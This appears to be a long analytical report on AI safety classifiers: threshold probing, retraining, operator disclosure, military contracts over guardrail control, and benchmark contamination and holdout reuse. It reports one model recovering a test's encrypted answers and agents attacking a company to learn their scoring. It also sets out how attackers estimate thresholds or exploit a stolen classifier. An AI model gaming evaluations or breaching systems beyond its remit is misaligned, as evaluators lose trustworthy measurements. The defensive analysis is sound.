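Using several classifiers makes a guardrail harder to imitate, because a copy has to reproduce all of them. Adding classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. In an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues on a sample of prompts from human testers, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% against one that also had an input classifier, and 0.5% against one with both input and output classifiers.

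A combined score also hides from the caller which classifier was triggered. Separate input and output classifiers are easier to tell apart, because the input classifier blocks a request before the answer starts and the output classifier stops the answer partway through.

Regularly retraining a classifier makes what an attacker has learned about it outdated. Anthropic tested this by splitting about 16,000 prompts from its human testers by date and training a new classifier on generated variations of the attacks in the earlier half. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

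These numbers come from a classifier that was trained on similar attacks. Retraining on a schedule, without new examples, would probably move the boundary much less. If an attacker needs 90 days of verdicts to build a copy and the developer retrains every 30 days, two thirds of those verdicts come from older versions, but most would still match the current version's verdicts.

### Adding noise to the threshold

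A developer could also change the threshold slightly at random for each request, so that callers can't measure it precisely. This idea comes from general security engineering. Anthropic's papers describe classifiers that act on a plain threshold, and the company has not reported randomizing it.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold is usually between 0.65 and 0.75. If a caller could take one noisy reading of the gap between a request's score and the threshold, the typical error would be 0.05. But sending the same request n times and averaging the readings would reduce the error to 0.05/√n. With 100 readings, it would be 0.005, which is smaller than the steps in which the developer sets the threshold.

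When a guardrail returns only verdicts, adding independent noise can help the attacker. If a request scores 0.72 and the threshold is fixed at 0.70, the guardrail refuses it every time, and repeating it reveals nothing new. With the noise, the guardrail refuses it about 66% of the time. By counting refusals, the attacker can estimate how close the request is to the threshold, with an error of about 0.006 after 100 tries if they know the size of the noise. This reveals most of what the developer hid by withholding scores. Worse, the request now gets through about 34% of the time, so someone who sends it five times has an 88% chance of at least one pass.

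The developer can prevent this by calculating the noise from the request and a secret key:

1. Remove trivial differences from the text, such as extra spaces and capital letters.
2. Put the text and the key through a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key.
3. Convert the output into a noise value with the intended standard deviation.
4. Add this value to the threshold and compare the score with the result.

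The same request now always gets the same noise, so repeating it reveals nothing and never changes the verdict. The noise calculation shouldn't include the account name, or an attacker could get fresh noise by opening another account. The developer also has to keep the key stable, because each new key gives every request another chance to pass.

An attacker can largely average out keyed noise by sending near-duplicates of a request. Changing one word produces a new noise value but may hardly change the underlying score, so averaging over a hundred variations works nearly as well as averaging over a hundred repeats with independent noise. Each variation is also another chance to get past the guardrail. The developer could apply the same noise to all requests with a similar meaning, but then an unlucky draw would relax the guardrail for a whole topic.

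The noise also makes the guardrail refuse some honest users. The historian's question scores 0.66, so it always passes at a fixed threshold of 0.70. With noise of 0.05, the guardrail would refuse about one in five versions of the question. If the developer allowed the noise only to lower the threshold, so that no extra harmful requests got through, the guardrail would refuse the historian about 42% of the time.

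A fixed threshold already makes it useless to repeat an identical query. Keyed noise therefore mainly avoids the damage that independent noise would do, and makes results near the threshold somewhat harder to interpret. That benefit seems too small to justify more wrongful refusals and another key to protect. For most guardrails, watching for accounts that keep testing the threshold matters more than keeping a few bits of it secret.

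### What Anthropic published about its classifiers

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers show how much a developer can disclose about a guardrail that it is still using. Both systems start from a constitution, a plain-language list of topics to allow and block. A language model writes example requests and answers for each topic. The team varies these, for instance by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreak techniques, and trains the classifiers on the results. Sharma and colleagues also publish the constitution they used for chemical weapons.

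*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 405 people were invited to attack an early version of the guardrail. An estimated 183 took part actively, for a total of about 4,700 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a collection of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The evidence from human attackers and the evidence of low refusal rates therefore come from different systems.

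Cunningham and colleagues closed much of that gap by measuring both on the same systems. Their newer design reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The table compares their version of the older design with three successors. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
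|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and plausible, since a probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, we would expect 198,000 attempts to uncover one or two vulnerabilities, and testers found one. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty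 programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The improvement in refusal rates also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and their third system refused even less than the final one.

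Anthropic has published the method, the test results and the weights for combining the two scores. Knowing those weights, 0.55 and 0.45, helps an attacker little, because the team found that equal weights, which an attacker could have guessed, worked almost as well. The papers don't give the threshold values or release the trained classifiers. For example, they report only that the threshold for the first stage of the third system is low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

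An outsider therefore can't tell how closely the current production settings match those that testers attacked. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledges that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false positives, so they might be less robust. The later results are for a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and don't show what settings protect other models. A customer that wants to rely on those results should ask whether the same classifiers and thresholds guard the model it is buying, which Anthropic could answer without revealing any parameter or threshold values.

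### What losing a classifier would cost

Anthropic estimates that adjusting its guardrail's classifiers after someone finds a jailbreak often takes 1 to 10 days. If the jailbreak exposes a fundamental weakness, Anthropic estimates that developing a new defence or architecture takes weeks to months.

A leaked threshold may not need a repair. Retraining a classifier after a theft takes less than an hour, but the developer doesn't know which weaknesses the thief has found in private, and the new classifier may share them.

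Anthropic expects that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available for at most one day in every five to ten, based on how hard they are to find and how quickly it can notice and fix them. A thief who has the classifier undermines both assumptions. If the thief prepares six unrelated jailbreaks, uses a new one each time the developer fixes the last, and each takes five days to notice and fix, the thief has 30 days of access. That is long enough to matter because Anthropic's main concern is help with a weapon over weeks or months. The total could be lower, since Anthropic reports that defending against one category of jailbreak can also help against new ones, or much higher if fixing one of the six requires a redesign.

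A developer can prepare for the theft of its classifier by keeping a replacement ready that was trained on different data or from a different base model. The developer has to pay to train and test a guardrail it may never use, but it could then replace a stolen classifier in days instead of months.

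## Giving operators what they need without giving up control

When a developer retrains a classifier, or replaces one that a thief has copied, the hospital's guardrail may suddenly start refusing different questions. The pharmacists need to know that the guardrail has changed and what to do when it refuses a question about a dose, but they don't need the new threshold. Most of what an operator needs to know is how the guardrail behaves, which the operator sees anyway.

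### Six things an operator needs

The list below comes from general engineering practice and leaves aside anything the law requires developers to tell deployers.

| What the operator needs | What the hospital does with it | Does it reveal a threshold or parameter? |
|---|---|---|
| The categories the guardrail blocks | Warns staff which questions may fail | No |
| Error rates on its kind of traffic | Plans how many pharmacists to have on call | Only to someone who also has the classifier and the traffic |
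| Notice of changes | Retests its prompts in time | Slightly: the direction of the change |
| A distinct code for a guardrail block | Tells a refusal from a network fault | No, only the verdict |
| A route of appeal | Gets wrongful refusals corrected | Slightly: one more verdict per appeal |
| Exemptions after vetting | Does legitimate work that the guardrail would block | No, but a stolen account becomes more dangerous |

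The hospital can measure some of the error rate itself. If its pharmacists review 100 of a month's 600 refusals at random and judge 90 to be legitimate questions, then about 540 of the refusals were mistakes, give or take 35, and the guardrail wrongly blocked about 0.09% of the month's 600,000 requests. The hospital needs the developer's estimate of how many harmful requests got through, because counting them itself would mean reading the other 599,400 requests.

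Published averages are a poor substitute. OpenAI reports in a document about its moderation model that adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a classifier's accuracy over every possible threshold. It therefore doesn't reveal the threshold in use, but a hospital also can't use it to work out how many of its questions will fail.

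The distinct code matters because software that mistakes a refusal for a network fault will usually resend the request. The repeats use up the hospital's rate limit and may look like probing. Anthropic marks a refusal with a dedicated stop reason, while Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini API return an error with a code such as "content_filter" or "safety".

Operators also need to know when a guardrail hasn't run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered. The only sign is an error message where the filter's results would normally appear in the response. A hospital that checks only for refusals would miss it. The hospital's software should check for this message and withhold the answer if it appears, but shouldn't show the message to patients, since an attacker could use it to learn when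 filtering is off.

An appeal usually requires someone at the developer to look at the refused request. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* asks customers who report a problem through a feedback button to include the specific prompt but no private information. That is difficult for a hospital whose prompts are full of patient details. For one kind of refusal, Anthropic tells customers to contact support with the request's ID if rewording doesn't help. An ID contains no patient data, but it helps only if the developer still has the request in its logs. In either case, the developer should say whether the refusal was a mistake, but not how close the score was to the threshold.

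### What four services let operators see and change

Azure's classifiers sort text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) for each of four subjects: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks medium and high. Every customer can make it stricter or looser, separately for prompts and answers, and can choose a different configuration for a single request. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label text without blocking anything. According to the documentation for Azure's older portal, only "managed customers" can apply, and nobody can currently become one.

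An Azure customer therefore knows and chooses its threshold, but the threshold is a label such as "medium", and Microsoft decides which texts get that label. If Microsoft retrained the classifier, the same setting could produce different decisions.

Google's *Safety settings* describes a similar scale for the Gemini API. Customers can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, extend the block to medium or low probability, or turn the filter off. The filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Customers can't turn off protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. The scale measures how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing someone, although many people would consider the slashing more severe.

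Google's cloud platform also returns the scores. A sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters* gives a probability score of 0.95422274 for dangerous content, although the page says scores are rounded to one decimal place. Each score comes with a level, such as medium for 0.716 and high for 0.954 in the samples, so a customer who collected enough responses could work out the cutoffs between levels. This probably does little harm, because an operator that can turn the filter off has no reason to evade it. The operator's users might, so the operator shouldn't pass the scores on to them.

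OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free endpoint that flags content but doesn't block it, so the operator decides what to do with the results. The operator sends a text or an image and gets back a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, none of them specific to biological or chemical weapons. The documentation doesn't give the score at which a flag turns to yes. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user argued that returning this cut-off would save developers from guessing it.

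Anthropic's classifiers are the least adjustable of the four. Operators can't change the threshold for any of the five refusal categories, one of which covers help with building competing AI models. They can choose up to three other models to try after a refusal, or let Anthropic choose one. Anthropic doesn't publish which fallback it chooses for each model, but every response includes the name of the model that wrote it.

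Anthropic's billing rules also show operators roughly where wrongful refusals are rare, without revealing anything about thresholds to attackers. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to make large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards more expensive. As of September 2026, it charged in three categories, including "bio", because it measured few false positives in them. It didn't charge in "cyber" or the general harms category, which suggests that wrongful refusals are more common there.

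| Service | Operators can see | Operators can change | Fixed by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filters | Severity level, and the level at which the filter blocks | That level; off only with approval | The classifiers and what each level means |
| Gemini filters | Which filter blocked a request; on Google Cloud, also scores | The blocking level, including off | Child-safety and similar blocks |
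| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Flags and 13 scores | Their own cut-offs, since the endpoint blocks nothing | The model, and the unpublished cut-off for flags |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Refusal, category, and which model answered | Fallback models; exemptions by application | Thresholds and classifiers |

The adjustable filters mostly cover content whose acceptability depends on the business. A children's charity and a company writing dialogue for a violent video game can reasonably want different levels, and each would suffer much of the harm from a bad choice. The fixed protections cover harms to people outside the contract, such as abused children or the victims of a weapon. None of the four companies presents this distinction as its rule, and Google's adjustable "dangerous content" category doesn't fit it neatly. But a developer deciding which thresholds to let operators set could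 start by asking who would be hurt if an operator set them badly.

The providers differ most on notice of changes. Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, so an operator who stays on that version needs no notice. But an attacker's knowledge of the filter also stays current, and customers have to wait for a new version to get a better filter. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A hospital that alerts a nurse whenever a patient's message scores above 0.8 for self-harm could start missing patients after an upgrade, without changing anything itself. The hospital should keep a set of test messages and rerun them regularly.

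### Exemptions for vetted customers

Some operators do work that looks like an attack. A hospital's security team may need to analyse malware found on its network, and no single threshold can allow this work while stopping the people who wrote the malware. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers and relaxes the cyber safeguards for customers the company has checked.

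| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

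Extortion, election interference and several other activities remain banned in every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The programme's public description lists kinds of work but no scores. Anthropic could be raising a threshold for these customers or switching a classifier off, and the customers don't need to know which.

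Because an exemption is valuable to a thief, most of the conditions concern the customer's security. Even the lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication and new access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant authentication, and long-lived keys will no longer work. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from these accounts to look for misuse.

The hospital's pharmacists couldn't use this programme because it covers only computer security. Anthropic described exemptions from its biological weapons classifiers in 2025, but they require an established relationship with the company, so they are less help to a new customer.

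In an earlier version of the programme's page, Anthropic explained why it might turn an organisation down. It considers whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. Governments also differ from most operators because they can bargain over the guardrail itself.

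### Two contracts with the US Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, negotiated with several AI developers over the use of their models on classified networks. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted the contract to ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

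OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February. The contract text reproduced in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", with limits tied to existing law and policy. OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates with full discretion, including over running and updating the classifiers. It also says that its own security-cleared staff stay involved. The contract passages OpenAI published don't mention these points about the guardrails.

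The evidence about Google's agreement is weaker. In late April the news site The Information reported its terms, citing one unnamed person. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) summarises the report as saying that Google has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and that the contract gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Reuters couldn't verify the report. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the arrangement was an amendment to an existing contract.

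Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites another unnamed source confirming that the deal allows all lawful use, but relies on The Information for the term about safety settings. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised that term in a public post under his own name, but the post doesn't show whether he had read the contract.

| Question | OpenAI | Google |
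|---|---|---|
| What may the department do? | Anything lawful, within listed limits (published contract text) | Anything lawful (unnamed sources) |
| Who decides on changes to the guardrail? | OpenAI (company statement) | The government can request changes, and Google has to help (one unnamed source) |
| Can the developer's system refuse a lawful request? | Yes (company statement) | Apparently only until the government asks for a change (a lawyer's reading) |

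In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research institute LawAI, said that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract appeared to lack this requirement, but Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the text and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

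Both stories have developed since then. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language against domestic surveillance, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new language doesn't concern who controls the guardrails. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May the department named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. This confirms that an agreement exists but not the reported term about filters. In September, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on records it had sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anyone relying on the terms above should check them against those records.

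### The case for each arrangement

A developer that keeps control of its guardrail can repair it as soon as someone finds a jailbreak, without asking the customer. OpenAI also argues that control lets it verify for itself that the department respects the agreed limits. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, as saying that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. This seems right as far as it goes, because a clause helps only once somebody notices a violation, while a classifier can stop a request immediately. OpenAI's insistence on the cloud fits this reasoning, since ordinary software can't reliably protect a guardrail on a customer's own machines.

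However, a classifier can't determine from a request whether there is legal authority behind it. A request to match phone locations to names looks the same with or without a warrant. An unnamed source quoted by The Verge, whose criticism Glover repeats, also doubted that keeping the models in the cloud achieves much. Mass surveillance needs the cloud anyway, and much of the work of finding and tracking a target happens there before any weapon fires. OpenAI could therefore fully control its guardrail and still have limited control over what the department does with the answers.

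The government held that private companies have no right to dictate how it conducts national security operations. There is a reasonable argument for this. Military officials answer to courts and Congress, whereas the people who set a classifier's threshold answer to their employer. A wrongful refusal during a rescue could cost lives, and it is hard to plan around a guardrail that someone outside the chain of command can tighten overnight. But according to Mulligan, the department didn't ask OpenAI to change how its models behave and was content for them to refuse requests. It objected only to usage policies that would govern its operational decisions. If that is accurate, the reported term in Google's contract gives the department more than it had asked of OpenAI two months earlier.

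The department can also deal with an unhelpful guardrail by buying from several companies. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said relying too heavily on one vendor "is never a good thing".

The weak point of the reported Google term is the word "lawful". Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. If Google has to remove whatever blocks a lawful use, its filters can't prevent that analysis. Relaxing a filter for a whole department also greatly increases the number of accounts worth stealing.

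A narrower right to request changes would be easier to defend. The operator could ask to change one category for named users until a set date. The developer would have to answer within a fixed time and give reasons if it refused, and both sides would keep a record. This is close to what Anthropic offers security teams, but adds a deadline for the developer's answer.

None of these accounts describes a dispute over whether the government may know a threshold, so a promise to keep thresholds confidential would not settle the disagreements they describe. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the department could know every setting and still be unable to change one. Google's reported terms would let it have a filter loosened without learning its threshold. A contract should therefore state separately who may read each setting, who may change it, who may ask for a change and who has to be told.

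### A notice without the number

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for chemical weapons from 0.72 to 0.70 without changing the classifier. Only requests that score above 0.70 and up to 0.72 will get a different result. If the developer has kept the hospital's traffic for the last 30 days, it can rescore those 600,000 requests, count the ones in that range and have someone review a sample. It could then send this notice two weeks before the change.

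| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| What changes | The chemical weapons guardrail will refuse slightly more requests. Other categories stay the same. |
| When | 9 March, 06:00 UTC, when version 14 replaces version 13 |
| Effect on your service | About 26 refusals a day instead of 20, judging by your last 30 days |
| Which requests | Mostly questions about toxic doses and about mixing cleaning products |
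| Expected mistakes | Of 100 newly refused requests we reviewed, 92 were legitimate |
| What you can do | Test your prompts on version 14 from 23 February |
| If a refusal is wrong | Send us the request ID. We reply within two working days. |

The hospital can act on every line. It knows that about five or six more legitimate questions a day will fail, and which staff will be asking them. A figure as high as 92% is expected in a hospital, where almost nobody who asks about poisons intends any harm. If the hospital thinks too many legitimate questions will fail, it can object before the change takes effect.

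The notice reveals very little. Suppose the hospital knows only that the threshold is one of the eight values from 0.68 to 0.75, and considers every pair of old and new values equally likely. Learning that the new value is lower leaves 28 of the 64 pairs possible and reduces the hospital's uncertainty about the current threshold from 3 bits to about 2.6. The refusal counts would reveal more to someone who could compute the scores, but the hospital can't, and it would notice the increase in refusals on its own within a week or two.

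During the test period, anyone who can send the same request to both versions can look for requests that pass one and fail the other. Those requests must score very close to the threshold, so a list of them would give an attacker a useful starting point. The developer can limit the test to prompts the hospital has already used and count refusals on both versions towards the same daily limit.

Two weeks' warning is also wrong for some changes. If the developer is tightening a guardrail because someone has found a jailbreak, early notice tells attackers how long they have to use it. The developer should instead notify the hospital when the change takes effect, without saying what prompted it. The hospital should hear beforehand when the developer is loosening a guardrail, because patients also use the website and the hospital may want to add its own filter.

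## Protecting test questions and answer keys

Test questions, often with their answers, can end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. If the model memorises the answers, the test stops working, and the hospital may never notice. By contrast, it will notice within weeks if its guardrail starts refusing more questions.

### What a leaked test measures

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately put a test in training data to measure the effect. They used MATH, a public benchmark with 5,000 test problems in competition mathematics. They trained language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the problems and solutions, using a separate training run for each combination of model size and number of copies.

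With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped close to the maximum. The models had memorised particular solutions without getting any better at mathematics. When the team changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which solved almost nothing.

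Even a single copy had a measurable effect. The team looked at the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is higher the less probable a model finds them, and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the computation spent on training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training text, E was 3.594. Almost all the models that had seen one copy of the test had a lower loss than that, so on this curve no amount of extra training on clean text could match one leaked copy. The claim depends on extending a curve from small models to infinity, and the models with one copy still solved almost none of the problems.

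The results of these experiments don't show how much a leak would help a current commercial model. Commercial models are far larger, and their real skills would be hard to separate from memorised answers. In the experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text reduced this effect.

An evaluator who suspects a leak can try rewording the questions or raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated models and up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. If the score falls sharply, the model had probably memorised the answers. A smaller drop or none doesn't rule out a leak, since a large model might recognise a reworded question.

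Developers have trouble ruling out contamination in their own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, but warns that contamination may have inflated it. It calls decontamination, the removal of test material from training data, "not an exact science".

Evaluators sometimes leak test questions themselves. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers sent questions through services whose terms didn't rule out training on them. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked examples from 263 benchmarks.

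### Five protections and whom they stop

The table lists five common protections, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | Whom it stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Developers who filter their data for it | Anyone who ignores or removes it |
| Encrypted file with a published key | Programs that collect web text automatically | Anyone who looks up the key |
| Public and private split | Anyone who has only the public questions | The developer of a hosted model, which receives the private ones |
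| Server that returns only scores | Participants who want to read the answers | Participants who solve the questions or learn from the scores |
| No-logging contract | A developer that keeps its word and makes no mistakes | A developer that cheats or has an accident |

A canary string is a long random code that an evaluator puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. An evaluator can also ask a finished model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has probably seen the file. But neither check detects questions that someone has copied into a blog post without the code. Rajore and colleagues point out that a model trained on the English version of a test may also carry the answers over to versions in other languages.

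BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of how well models find obscure facts on the web, has 1,266 questions. Its answers are encrypted, but the key is in the public source code. A program that collects web pages for training will pick up only scrambled text, so the encryption helps against accidental contamination. It doesn't protect the answers from anyone who goes looking for them. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answers while taking the test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

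The effect on the model's score was small. Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong after improving its checks, which lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test with several copies of the model working together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers, blocked the pages that leaked them and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 got five right when Anthropic reran its 11 flagged questions in the same way. The greater burden is probably that someone now has to check how a model arrived at each answer.

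Evaluators should guard rubrics and scoring code from the model under test as carefully as they guard the answers. According to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

A private set of test questions offers more protection than a published key because the questions and answers aren't on the web. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its ARC-AGI puzzles and scores models on others that it keeps private. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so a score on those would show little about how well the model handles new ones. The foundation reported a score of 94% for the model on the private puzzles. For its safety benchmark, AILuminate, the industry consortium MLCommons also keeps a reserve of prompts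 that no model has ever processed.

Splitting a test into public and secret halves can also reveal a leak. Suppose the hospital divides its 200 dosing questions at random, publishes 100 and keeps the rest secret. A model that hasn't seen either half should score about the same on both. With halves this small, a gap of more than about 13 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

Score-only servers are common in machine learning competitions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual format at Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions. Participants can read the test questions but not the answers, and they submit a list of predictions and get back a score. This format keeps participants from copying the answer key, but they can still pay experts to solve the questions.

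None of these measures hides the questions from the developer of a hosted model. The evaluator can ask the developer to agree by contract not to store the questions or train on them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts have long kept outside tests confidential, but warn that they may not prevent accidental leaks. Even a willing developer may struggle to recognise test questions among millions of ordinary requests. The hospital could help by sending its test from a separate account that the developer excludes from training, but then the developer would know which requests were a test and could give them special treatment.

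### How much a score gives away

A server that returns only scores still reveals something about the answer key. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The key then holds 100 bits of information. An exact score has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most about 6.7 bits. Fifteen scores reveal less than 100 bits, so an attacker needs at least 16 to be sure of recovering the whole key. If the server rounds scores to the nearest ten, each score has only 11 possible values and reveals at most about 3.5 bits, so the attacker needs at least 29.

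A real attacker would need more submissions, because random answers mostly score near 50, so an exact score for a random submission reveals only about 4.4 bits on average. The most obvious method, changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls, takes 100 submissions. Software can send that many in minutes, but five exact scores reveal at most a third of the key, so limiting submissions protects it better than rounding scores does.

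An attacker can also raise their score without recovering the whole key. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which someone submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. Each kept submission agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and combining them adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random submissions should raise the score from 50% to about 61%. The improvement grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers.

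Blum and Hardt tried this attack on 12,000 random answers, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The public score improved as the attack went on, but the attack's answers were no better than chance on the other 8,000. Their proof that the attack works applies whenever scores are rounded more finely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers used for the public ranking. For 4,000 answers that threshold is 1.6 percentage points, and Kaggle's rounding, to a thousandth of a percentage point, was much finer.

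Honest teams can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 more in a holdout set, which is data kept back for testing. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst picked 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined them and tested the result on the holdout set again, where it appeared to be over 63% accurate. The holdout set was no longer an independent check, because the analyst had used it to choose the measurements.

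Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if nobody learns anything from the feedback. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and published only the best. Suppose 27 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, took a 100-question test and made independent errors. The best would score about 79% on average. An evaluator should therefore ask how many versions a developer has tested and publish that number with the score.

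### Rationing the feedback

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, a way of answering many questions about a private test set without letting people tailor their models to it. It needs a second set of similar questions that developers can use freely for practice. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The server calculates the model's average score on the practice set and on the private set.
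2. If the gap between them is smaller than a set margin, the server returns the practice score. The developer learns only that this score is about right.
3. If the gap is larger, the server returns the private score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the server stops answering.

The server also adds noise to the margin so that developers can't find its exact value. Suppose the margin is four points and a model scores 81% on the practice questions. The server returns 81% if the model scores 79% on the private questions, but roughly 62% if it scores 62%. In the second case, the developer knows that the model is fitted too closely to the practice questions. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout's accuracy estimate was valid to within the four-point margin.

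The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than most AI evaluations have. For 100 queries, a budget of one and a 95% chance that every answer is within ten points of the truth, the theorem requires about 1.4 million private questions. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend these settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their simulation. Even so, an evaluator with a few hundred questions shouldn't claim that the theorem protects them.

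Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. It doesn't need a practice set. The table shows the scores it reports with a margin of five points, rounded to the nearest five.

| Submission | Real score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 3 | 66 | 65 |
| 4 | 63 | 65 |
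| 5 | 69 | 65 |
| 6 | 71 | 70 |

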